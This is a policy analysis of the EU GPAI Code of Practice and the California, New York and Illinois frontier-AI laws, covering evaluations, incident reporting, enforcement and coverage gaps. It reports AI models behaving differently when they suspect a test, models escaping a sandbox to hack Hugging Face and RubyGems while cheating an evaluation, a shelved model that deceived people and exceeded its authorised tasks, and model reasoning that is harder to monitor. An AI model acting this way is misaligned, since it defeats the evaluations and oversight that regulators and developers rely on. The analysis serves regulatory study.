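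The developer supplies nearly all the evidence. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power, test results and similar matters.

### The framework and the people behind it

A signatory must state in its framework how it judges risk and who in the company is responsible for it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance, which means checking that the whole process works. The document, which includes a checklist, concentrates on how companies assign these roles because this needed more clarification than the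 Code's rules on resources and risk culture. The Commission published it in October 2026, more than a year after the duties began.

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' policies with the Code's requirements on governance, without scoring them. The institute found no safety framework for three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. The other five compared as follows.

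| | Who decides on release | Who oversees the process | Audits in the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Chief executive and a designated safety officer, then the board and a trust | Board and trust | Of the security programme |
| **OpenAI** | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | A board committee that can reverse decisions | Independent security audits for high-capability models |
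| **Google DeepMind** | Internal councils approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold | An internal safety council | Mentioned only as an example of a safeguard |
| **Meta** | A leadership team, with unclear membership | Unclear | None |
| **xAI** | Not clearly defined | None named | None |

The comparison is dated because it used frameworks from 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic published the documents they now use for legal compliance. It also compares only what companies published. An internal council may rarely overrule anyone, and a company that says little in public may have told the AI Office much more. Meta never signed the Code. xAI's gaps are the most informative because xAI signed the safety chapter but had named no one for several jobs the chapter requires.

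Because the American states legally bind a large developer to its own framework, the developer has a reason to word it vaguely. A promise to run "appropriate" tests is much harder to break than a promise to run a particular test before every release, which is easy to check.

### What a test before release can establish

According to METR, the Code recommends that companies give evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release so that their work isn't rushed. Where appropriate, evaluators should also get a version of the model with few safeguards, to see what it can do. Companies should bring in outside evaluators for each new frontier model, and again at least every six months for their most capable ones. They can skip outside evaluation for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed.

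Even a careful test measures risk only indirectly. It covers a few thousand tasks over a few weeks, but the risk comes from what the model will do for millions of users, some of them hostile, over a year or more.

A test result also depends on how refusals are scored. When testers ask a model to do something dangerous to find out whether it can, the model may refuse. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 such tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. It scores 70% by OpenAI's method, 40% if refusals count as failures, and 57% if the testers leave them out. A company whose framework required extra protections at 60% would have to add them only under OpenAI's method.

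OpenAI made the cautious choice and disclosed it. Martino Lena complains that the rules don't require companies to identify such choices as judgements, so a regulator may read them as technical facts. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points where developers make these choices and require companies to explain what they did at each. That would help the office compare companies, though the office would still have to decide which explanations were good enough.

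### Models that suspect a test

A harder problem is that the model may be able to tell it is being tested. If it behaves differently when it suspects a test, the result can be badly wrong.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation tasks but only 20% of real tasks, it will misbehave in about 1.4% of evaluation tasks and 8.2% of real ones, six times as often. If it suspected a test equally often in both settings, it would misbehave equally often in both, so evaluators need to know how often it suspects a test in each.

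A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test resembles the defeat device in Volkswagen's diesels, but someone at Volkswagen had to decide to cheat. A model may learn to recognise tests without anyone designing it to, because tests look artificial or because its training data describes how researchers evaluate AI. An honest developer can therefore get a misleading result, even though it has its own reasons to want a correct one. Penalties for fraud would do little to prevent this, although a company that knew of the problem and left it out of its report would be at fault.

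More realistic tests help, and so does monitoring the model's behavior after release. Evaluators can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which is how they often notice that a model suspects a test, but this method is becoming less dependable. Martino Lena reports that OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than before and released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment (its tendency to behave as its developers intend) as the main safeguard. But alignment is hard to measure when a model suspects it is being tested.

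Outside testing often still depends on the developer's consent. Martino Lena notes, for example, that Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, access to Mythos 5.1 before release. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can insist on access. It has asked experts how to carry out "embedded" evaluations of the most capable models, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

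### Who heard about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment and hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An escape from control that led to a cyberattack is close to what the drafters of every frontier-model law had in mind, so the incident is a good test of the duty to report.

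| Who | What they were told | Under which duty |
|---|---|---|
| **The public** | OpenAI confirmed the break-in within days, in late July | None; OpenAI chose to publish |
| **The EU's AI Office** | OpenAI reportedly filed a serious incident report | The AI Act's duty to report "without undue delay", though lawyers disagree about whether it applied |
| **California** | The state said the event fell below its reporting threshold | None under SB 53 |
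| **New York and Illinois** | No report was due | Their laws were not yet in force |

The European entry is the least certain. The claim that OpenAI filed a report comes from *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), an article for a company that sells compliance training. The filing date does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. Herbosch (2026) concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the break-in, but that developers might not have to report similar incidents in future. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by its consequences, such as death, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. If a model breaks into another company but is caught before it does much damage, the event may not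 meet this definition, even though it reveals a great deal about the model.

Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state decided the attack did not meet the threshold in SB 53. That decision follows from the law's wording, which counts a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured and has only a narrow separate category for models that deceive their developers. New York's and Illinois's definitions are almost identical, so their shorter 72-hour deadline, which applies only to covered events, would probably have made no difference.

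In September, OpenAI confirmed that some of its systems had infiltrated RubyGems, a site that distributes code to programmers, in May, two months before the July attack. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026), RubyGems had to stop new registrations for four days and remove more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI said the systems were only trying to get internet access for harmless tasks.

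Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. The article treats the report as a legal requirement but notes that the Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be, which leaves the company to interpret its own duty. The Code's deadline depends on when the company finds out about an incident, so a developer that watches its agents less closely can report later without breaking the rule.

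Anthropic and Google have since disclosed that their own models reached outside organisations' systems during tests, three in each case. The public learned about all of these cases because the companies published them. Fischer and Presta (2026) observed in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts. The largest developers have been fairly open so far, under intense public attention. A reporting duty is most needed when a company would rather stay silent, and these incidents do not show what would happen then.

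### What the AI Office can do, and has done

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate models itself and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or make the company withdraw or recall it. These powers apply wherever the company has its headquarters. Stan (2026) pointed out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a company for refusing to answer a request for information, even if it has broken no other rule.

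The unit that evaluates models reportedly has 36 people. If a thorough evaluation took six of them 20 working days, and each worked 220 days a year, the unit could complete 66 evaluations a year if it did nothing else. That would cover the leading developers' main releases, but not the hundreds of models that the Code's chairs expected to pass the compute threshold. The unit can surely complete fewer, because its staff must also read companies' reports and design new tests. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

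The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, to more than 30 companies. It asked how they protect their models from security threats, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release. It also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office separately pressed companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

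In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests about the summer's incidents. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

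By early December 2026, none of these requests had led to a public finding, an order or a fine. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. This is slow compared with model releases but quick for European regulation. The French fines on Google and Amazon over cookies came two and a half years after the GDPR took effect.

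An investigation would have to settle whether the Act covers these incidents, since they happened during tests and the Act exempts research. The Commission says a developer's duties run from the start of a model's large training run until its retirement. On this view, a company that lets a model escape in its laboratory has failed to assess and reduce risk, whether or not it has released the model. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no consensus. The Act is a product law focused on when a company places something on the market, and it is unclear how the office would use its powers, such as ordering a recall, over a model that is not yet on the market.

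If the sceptics are right, the office can enforce the rules on models sold in Europe but not at the earlier stage when all the known break-ins happened. The Commission has the better argument when a company was preparing the model for sale, because the Code expects signatories to assess such models throughout development. Its case is weaker for purely experimental models.

### California's first year and the Illinois audit

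SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but very little is publicly known about how California has used it. The state has announced no fines, and there is no public count of the incident reports or risk summaries that developers have sent to its Office of Emergency Services. The law requires that office to publish anonymised information about incidents every year, starting in 2027. Until then, the lack of public information could mean that companies are complying, that few events meet the law's definition of an incident, or that no one is checking carefully. The governor evidently thought the law was not enough, because in September he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported.

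Company staff may be a better source of evidence than official filings because their reports do not first pass through the developer's lawyers. California protects employees who work on risk if they report a specific and substantial danger to public safety, and Illinois has similar protections. The AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints and for companies that build products on someone else's model.

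Illinois will also require an outside audit from 2028. The auditor must understand frontier-model safety, have no financial interest in the developer and receive a fee that does not depend on the findings. The developer must provide the necessary material but can require the auditor to read it on the premises. The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, explain any significant departures and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

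Under the law, the auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety framework and does not have to judge whether a model is safe. Suppose a company commits in its framework to give each model 200 questions about making pathogens and to add protections if the model answers more than 60% correctly. A model scores 55% and the company releases it. The auditor can confirm that the company asked all 200 questions, recorded the score accurately and followed its own rule. The company would pass the audit even if biologists thought that a score of 30% was already dangerous.

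Procedural audits are still worth having. An auditor who checks that tests took place would catch many gaps like the ones German authorities found in chemical companies' dossiers, and a company that expects an audit is less likely to skip a test under deadline pressure. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

### What a breach costs

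For a company with $50 billion in worldwide turnover, the maximum penalties differ enormously.

| | Maximum fine | For this company |
|---|---|---|
| **EU, general-purpose models** | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion |
| **California** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for one violation |

The company takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. California would need to prove 1,500 separate violations, each with the maximum fine, to match the European figure. No court has yet decided how to count violations under SB 53.

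A fine deters a company that weighs only money if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the gain from the breach. The maximum European fine would deter such a company from skipping a safeguard to save $300 million if it thought the chance of paying was above one in five. A single Californian fine would not deter it even if payment were certain. For such a company, SB 53 works mainly through publicity, since investors, customers and other governments would hear that it had broken its own safety promises.

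The maximum European fine is also a weaker deterrent than it looks, because the Commission may impose much less and the company can appeal. The power to take a model off the market could matter more. The hypothetical developer that earns $4 billion a year in the strict market would lose about $1 billion in profit if the AI Office kept its model out for three months.

Neither a fine nor a ban ensures that the company fixes the fault. Under the Code, the company must send a final report within 60 days of resolving an incident, stating the root cause and what it did in response. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can simply say it has dealt with the problem, or that it has shut the model down and now uses another. He suggested that regulators could specify the corrections they expect, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company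 has solved the safety problem. A regulator can confirm that kind of correction directly. If the company instead retrains the model to stop breaking out of tests, the evidence that this worked will come from more tests, which the new model may also recognise as tests.

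## Where the rules fit catastrophic-risk priorities and where they miss

The coverage and timing of the rules matter as much as their enforcement. Even reliable tests and honest reports cannot prevent a catastrophe if the rules require them too late or for the wrong models.

### What a rule against catastrophes needs

The second International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts wrote under the leadership of Yoshua Bengio, came out in February 2026. According to a summary on Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, it makes no policy recommendations, but several of its findings bear on how to design a rule. Anthropic (2026) made explicit recommendations in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal to governments published in June. Between them, the two documents suggest six requirements:

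- The rule covers the worst outcomes, especially those that nobody can undo.
- It applies before harm occurs, including while a company trains a model and uses it internally.
- It protects model weights, because nobody can recall them once they are public.
- Someone has the power to stop a dangerous model.
- It binds every developer capable of building one.
- It leaves room for dangers that nobody has named yet.

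People who accept all six can still disagree about priorities. The international report found that experts differ widely on how likely humans are to lose control of AI. Anthropic ranks loss of control among the four risks that matter most, along with biological weapons, cyber offence and AI that automates AI research. Its list leaves out harmful manipulation, which is on the Code's list. The international report found that AI-generated content can change people's beliefs in experiments. It found little evidence of large-scale manipulation, but noted that this would be hard to detect.

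The report calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for better evidence may leave people unprotected. Evidence can go out of date quickly. In February the report found that AI systems were not yet carrying out cyberattacks fully autonomously, and in July two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face.

The international report also emphasizes making society more resilient, for example with plans for responding to incidents, and Anthropic recommends that governments invest in this. None of the four regimes does much about resilience, so even a well-designed rule for developers would provide only part of the protection.

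The table gives an assessment of the Code and the state laws on each requirement. The section numbers for the state laws come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which New York and Illinois follow closely.

| Requirement | The Code | The state laws |
|---|---|---|
| **Worst outcomes** | Mostly met: CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control always count (Appendix 1.4), but each company sets its own limit (Measure 4.1) | Partly met: harm must come from one incident and in a listed way (22757.11(c)) |
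| **Action before harm** | Met for models a company means to sell (Measures 1.2 and 4.2); disputed for others | Partly met: internal use is covered, but only through plans and summaries (22757.12(a)(10) and (d)) |
| **Protection of weights** | Mostly met: specific security measures (Commitment 6, Appendix 4) | Weakly met: the company describes its own practices (22757.12(a)(7)) |
| **Power to stop a model** | Met: the company must not proceed (Measure 4.2), and the AI Office can act under the AI Act | Not met |
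| **Every capable developer** | Partly met: no revenue threshold, but a developer that stays out of the EU market may escape | Partly met: the main duties require revenue above $500 million (22757.11(j)) |
| **Unnamed dangers** | Met on paper, through an open search (Measure 2.1) | Not met: the list is closed |

The Code is better suited than the state laws to preventing catastrophes, except perhaps for models that a company uses but never sells. The state laws clearly cover those models but require little.

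### How much risk is acceptable

The Code sets no common limit on risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) contrasts this with aviation, where the American regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The article accepts that regulators can't yet write such limits for every AI risk, because the methods for measuring those risks are too immature.

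Without a common limit, nobody has to add up the risks that different companies accept. Suppose five developers each accept an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The probability that at least one does so within ten years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. If each accepted 0.1%, the probability would be about 5%. In both cases, every company could truthfully tell the AI Office that the risk from its own models was small.

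The Code also doesn't require a wider safety margin for irreversible harm. It requires only that the margin be appropriate for the risk. The AI Office could argue that an appropriate margin is much wider for a pandemic than for a power cut, but a company could dispute that.

The state laws have a different gap, which affects some of the most severe risks. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activities, so a risk from the military's lawful use of a model would fall outside it regardless of how many people it could kill. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

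### Between training and release

Companies often use a model themselves for months before they sell it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why this period can be riskier than the one after release. Staff may use versions that comply with any request, and may let the model change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Customers, journalists and outside researchers see none of this. By contrast, a nuclear plant has government inspectors on site while it operates.

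Suppose a developer finishes training a model in June, gives it to its own researchers immediately and releases it in December.

Under the Code, the developer must run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies, such as dates, amounts of computing power or increases in the number of users. The full assessment can wait until just before release, unless the lighter tests suggest a problem. But Measure 4.2 applies to development and use as well as release, and the Code's glossary defines use to include the developer's own. If the developer decided in July that the risks were unacceptable, it would have to reduce them before its researchers could keep using the model.

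In California, the developer would send the state about two summaries during those six months. The law requires a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a company that assesses less has less to report. The developer's framework must also describe how it reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that the law doesn't define that word. Thirty researchers running experiments day and night might or might not qualify, and the developer makes the first judgement. The law doesn't require the developer to stop, even if it concludes that the risk is high.

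A model can also change a lot between summaries. A company may retrain an internal model every week or connect it to new tools, because no customers need a stable version. Neither California nor New York specifies which changes require the company to update its summary early.

If the developer decides never to release the model, the state duties continue, but the European position becomes uncertain. AI Frontiers states flatly that models used only inside a company fall outside the Code. Pistillo treats the question as open, and Kwon and Casper think the AI Act's wording favours coverage. The disagreement turns on three provisions:

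- The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it for the company's own use.
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market or in service.
- Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research and development.

Kwon and Casper consider the last exemption narrow because research must be the model's sole purpose. A model that also screens job applicants or drafts contracts wouldn't qualify. This could have a perverse effect, since a model that only designs its successors has a better claim to the exemption than one that also answers questions for the legal department, even though the first may be much more dangerous.

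### AI that automates AI research

AI research isn't harmful in itself, but Pistillo summarises the concern that AI systems that design and train their successors could make capabilities grow explosively, until humans can no longer understand or control the result. Even a milder acceleration would leave less time to find and correct mistakes in each new model.

The final Code no longer names automated AI research as a separate risk, but it lists it among the capabilities that can give rise to systemic risk, and its definition of loss of control mentions models that autonomously create or improve other models. A signatory must also tell the AI Office how it has used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including any use of other AI to do so. A regulator who reads these reports carefully should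 therefore be able to anticipate the automation of AI research.

The state laws don't explicitly cover automated research. They apply to it only if it could contribute to one of the listed catastrophes, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic's proposal would require developers to test directly for automated research, because it could speed up or worsen the other three risks.

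A fixed reporting schedule can miss rapid changes inside an AI company. In a September 2026 post on measuring AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The Code requires an updated report on a company's most capable models at least every six months, so reports from February and August would have described very different laboratories. The Code does require an earlier update if a change in the model's use seriously undermines the case that its risks are acceptable, but the company itself has to notice the change and decide that it meets this condition.

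### Stolen weights and the power to stop

The Code has the most detailed rules on theft. At a minimum, a signatory must plan for attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, €1 million and no inside access. It must also guard against insiders, which Samwald and colleagues take to include a model that tries to copy itself out. A foreign intelligence agency would have far greater resources, but the Code requires protection against one only if it is among the "other expected threat actors". Anthropic's proposal treats sophisticated state attackers as an obvious threat to frontier weights.

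The security duty doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anybody can download, which is reasonable because a thief would gain little. It also ends if the company publishes the weights. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the company can no longer withdraw the model, so the most important check has to come before publication. The state laws don't prescribe particular security measures or require companies to report a theft that hurts nobody. Anthropic proposed making any theft of a covered model's weights reportable.

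None of the three states can order a developer to stop using or selling a model because it is dangerous. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but CSIS found no such provision in the newer state bills. In New York, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. According to the New York State Senate text, the statement only has to include names, addresses, owners and contacts. The state can fine a developer $1,000 a day for not filing, but the law doesn't let it refuse a filing because the model is unsafe.

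The federal government used a different power in June 2026, when its export controls led Anthropic to take two models offline. That month, the White House also set up a voluntary system for testing models before release.

Anthropic suggested that an agency could block further releases if a developer skipped a required evaluation, hired an unqualified evaluator or gave an evaluator too little access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency might have to go to court first, to limit abuse of this power. The proposal would give an American regulator some of the AI Office's power over releases, but it covers deployment, not training.

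### Capable developers below the revenue line

A developer's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A laboratory could raise $3 billion from investors, train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sell nothing. California would require it to report serious incidents, but not to write a safety framework or summarise the risks of using the model internally. If the laboratory also stayed out of the European market, it might have no duties under the AI Act either. Anthropic's proposal would cover it through an alternative threshold of $1 billion in annual research spending. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the proposed thresholds would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

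Regulators must also know which companies to watch. Kwon and Casper note that California has no register of covered developers. New York will publish a list of large developers that have filed, but the list won't show which models they use internally. Developers in China with no American or European business remain outside both systems.

### What companies did without being told to

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced precautions that can be compared with their legal duties.

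OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

In a 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

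The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's November report *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

| Precaution | Would the Code require it? | Would a state law? |
|---|---|---|
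| **Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra** | Yes, if the risks were unacceptable under OpenAI's own criteria | Only if OpenAI's framework committed it to do so |
| **Delaying training by six weeks** | Probably not, unless Anthropic foresaw an unacceptable risk | No |
| **Pausing general release** | Yes, if the filters left too much risk | Only under the company's own framework |
| **Waiting 14 days before research use** | No | No |
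| **Shared limits on capability** | No; each signatory sets its own tiers | No |

The rules match catastrophic-risk priorities most closely in the Astra decision. The Code lists deception and poor alignment with human intent among the sources of loss of control, and a signatory that found the resulting risk unacceptable would have had to act. OpenAI's published framework, which is also binding in California, contains a similar commitment. But a company's internal standards can be stricter than its legal criteria, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI had a duty to hold the model back or simply chose to.

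The law has much less to do with Anthropic's training delay. Measure 4.2 covers development, but it requires action only when risks are unacceptable or soon will be, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. No law contains anything like the 14-day wait. A signatory could choose the start of a model's research use as a trigger for light testing, but it could then use the model as soon as it judged the risk acceptable.

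A precaution that goes beyond the law may still have little value. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay in December and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. OpenAI's proposed limits also depend on a good measure of capability, and it suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push laboratories towards other training methods. Carmakers responded similarly to early exhaust limits by cutting the regulated gases, while nitrogen oxides rose.

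Still, Anthropic acted on training and internal research, the stages where the rules require least. It can also reverse these measures whenever it likes.

### When neglect cancels the gain

Whether the rules reduce overall risk depends on what happens to the dangers they don't name. Suppose the named dangers account for 60% of the total risk from frontier models, and the rules reduce them by 30%. That would lower total risk by 18%. But if companies give less attention to the other dangers, and the risk from those grows by 45%, the increase would cancel the reduction.

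More generally, if *s* is the share of risk from named dangers, *c* the proportion by which the rules cut it and *n* the proportion by which neglect increases the rest, the rules help only if

*s* × *c* > (1 − *s*) × *n*.

The table shows how much the unnamed risks would have to grow to cancel the gain.

| Named dangers' share of total risk | If the rules cut them by 30% | If the rules cut them by 10% |
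|---|---|---|
| **80%** | 120% | 40% |
| **60%** | 45% | 15% |
| **40%** | 20% | 7% |

The right-hand column may be more realistic, because only the additional effect of the rules counts. If developers would have cut the named dangers by 20% anyway, the rules contributed only ten points of a 30% fall. But companies would also have moved few staff because of the rules, so neglect of the unnamed risks should be smaller too. Some measures also reduce unnamed risks. If better security lowered the other 40% by a tenth, total risk in the original example would fall by 22 points instead of 18.

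These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The share of risk from named dangers is the hardest to estimate because the total includes dangers nobody has thought of. Asking experts for estimates would at least show how much they disagree, and records of incidents and near misses could show how often the danger was not on the list.

The size of the reduction in risk is easier to study. Signatories must give the AI Office a comparison of each risk with and without their safeguards. The office could check a sample of these comparisons with outside evaluators and publish the average change in risk. To isolate the effect of the rules, it could compare signatories with similar developers that haven't signed, although there are few such developers.

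To measure neglect, regulators would need to know how many hours developers spent on each kind of risk before and after the rules took effect. They should count compliance work separately. In the earlier staffing example, where protection grew with the square root of the number of people, moving 10% of the staff on each kind of safety work to writing reports would reduce protection against every risk by about 5%. Spending on lawyers would reduce protection much less, unless the money came out of the safety budget.

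The calculation also treats all risks as interchangeable, which few people would accept for irreversible harm. A rule could score well in the table and still be a mistake if it cut the risk of large but recoverable cyberattacks while slightly raising the risk of permanent loss of control.

### A floor or a ceiling

One argument for these laws is that they stop developers from weakening their safety commitments under competitive pressure. AI Frontiers describes the Code as a regulatory floor on which later rules can build. But California's law doesn't prevent developers from weakening their own frameworks, as long as they publish the changes and their reasons.

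The Code is firmer because it requires a signatory's framework to be at least "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology. When researchers find a better way to test for deception, the required standard can rise without an amendment to the Code.

The opposing argument is that a minimum becomes the most that anyone does. CSIS calls the measures common to all the frameworks a "minimum common denominator" and doubts they would be enough. California's governor gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, warning that a law covering only the largest models might give the public a false sense of security. Companies also have a reason to promise less when their frameworks are binding.

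So far, the evidence suggests that the strictest rule acts as a minimum that companies and states go beyond. OpenAI and Anthropic have both exceeded their legal duties. Illinois took California's template and added an audit, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from transparency to verification. But both companies acted while public concern about AI was unusually high, and the conduct of two companies doesn't show what the rest would do.

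The more serious danger is that Congress could pass a weak national law that overrides state laws. A state law that is useful as a first step could do harm if it became the national maximum. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California's transparency rules would be insufficient as a national law. Anthropic likewise wants Congress to leave state law alone unless it passes something at least as strong as the company's own proposal.

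### Lessons from privacy, chemicals and cars

The history of the GDPR suggests judging a rule by whether it changes conduct, not by how many companies adopt its visible parts, such as published frameworks. The Code does regulate some conduct by requiring tests, security measures and a decision on whether to proceed. Under the GDPR, regulators could start slowly and still protect people later, because most privacy harms are limited and repeated. France, for example, didn't fine Google over cookies until two and a half years after the GDPR took effect. But enforcement that slow would be useless after a model had helped someone start a pandemic.

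With chemicals, a duty to supply evidence on every product worked better than a list of banned substances, provided that someone checked the evidence before the market switched. The Code imposes this duty more fully than REACH does, since a signatory must assess a new model before selling it, whatever its expected sales. The state laws are closer to a list. The comparison with chemicals fails when people adapt deliberately. A paper mill replaced BPA because it needed a coating that worked, but an attacker who finds one route blocked will look for another that does as much damage. PFAS are the closest parallel to irreversible harm, but they build up over decades, so regulators have time to measure them and reduce further emissions, whereas someone can copy stolen model weights around the world in a day.

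Vehicle standards worked when tests measured something closely related to the harm and someone checked cars in real use. Training compute is only loosely related to danger, and most tests of AI models take place before release, in conditions that the model may distinguish from real use. Regulators could also measure millions of vehicles, estimate the deaths from a bad standard and recall faulty cars, advantages they lack with AI. Europe introduced road tests only after years of excess diesel emissions, but the tests still prevented a great deal of harm.

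In all three fields, regulators learned from failures that society survived. With irreversible catastrophes they may not get that chance, so they have to learn from near misses. Under the Code, a near miss can be a reason to update a model's risk assessment, but neither the Code nor the state laws require developers to report most near misses. New York's law also has no whistleblower protections, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, so an employee there who saw an unreported near miss would have less protection than one in California or Illinois. A duty to report escapes, thefts and failed safeguards, even when nobody was hurt, would give regulators evidence closer to what road tests gave them about diesel cars.

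## How a widely adopted rule is revised or weakened

Adding a duty to report near misses would take a different procedure in each regime. A developer can rewrite its own safety framework in a few weeks. California, New York and Illinois would each need a new law, because each has its own version of the definition that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet.

### Who can change each rule

| What changes | Who decides | How often or how fast |
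|---|---|---|
| **A company's framework** | The company | Reassessment at least every 12 months, sooner if something undermines it |
| **The reading of the Code** | The AI Office, through guidance | At any time |
| **The text of the Code** | The AI Office organises an update; each company chooses whether to sign | Review at least every two years |
| **The EU's compute threshold** | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | At any time |
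| **The AI Act** | Parliament and the member states | Over three years for the original, under one for the 2026 amendments |
| **A state law** | The legislature and the governor | About 19 months from first passage to taking effect, for New York's act |

Each year, a signatory reassesses whether its framework suits the risks it expects over the next 12 months and whether staff have followed it. According to Samwald and colleagues, a near miss at another company can require an early reassessment if the models are similar and the event suggests the risks are unacceptable. Anthropic and Google arguably had to check their frameworks too after two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face.

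The AI Office must review the Code by about July 2027. The European Commission lists new technology, changed risks and experience with the rules as reasons for an update, and says the office may propose a faster process. The office does not appear to have revised the Code in 2026 or opened a consultation on revising it. In September, the Commission was still offering companies the July 2025 text.

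A revised Code would not bind existing signatories automatically. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) explains that they would be invited to sign the new text, and that any company may withdraw at any time. A tougher Code could therefore lose signatories, which gives the AI Office a reason to ask for less. Leaving has a disadvantage, however, because the Commission expects a company outside the Code to explain its own measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code's one by one. The Code therefore remains the standard of comparison even for Meta, which has not signed it.

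Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update SB 53's definitions of the models and developers it covers. The department does not have to review the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

### Changing the reading instead of the text

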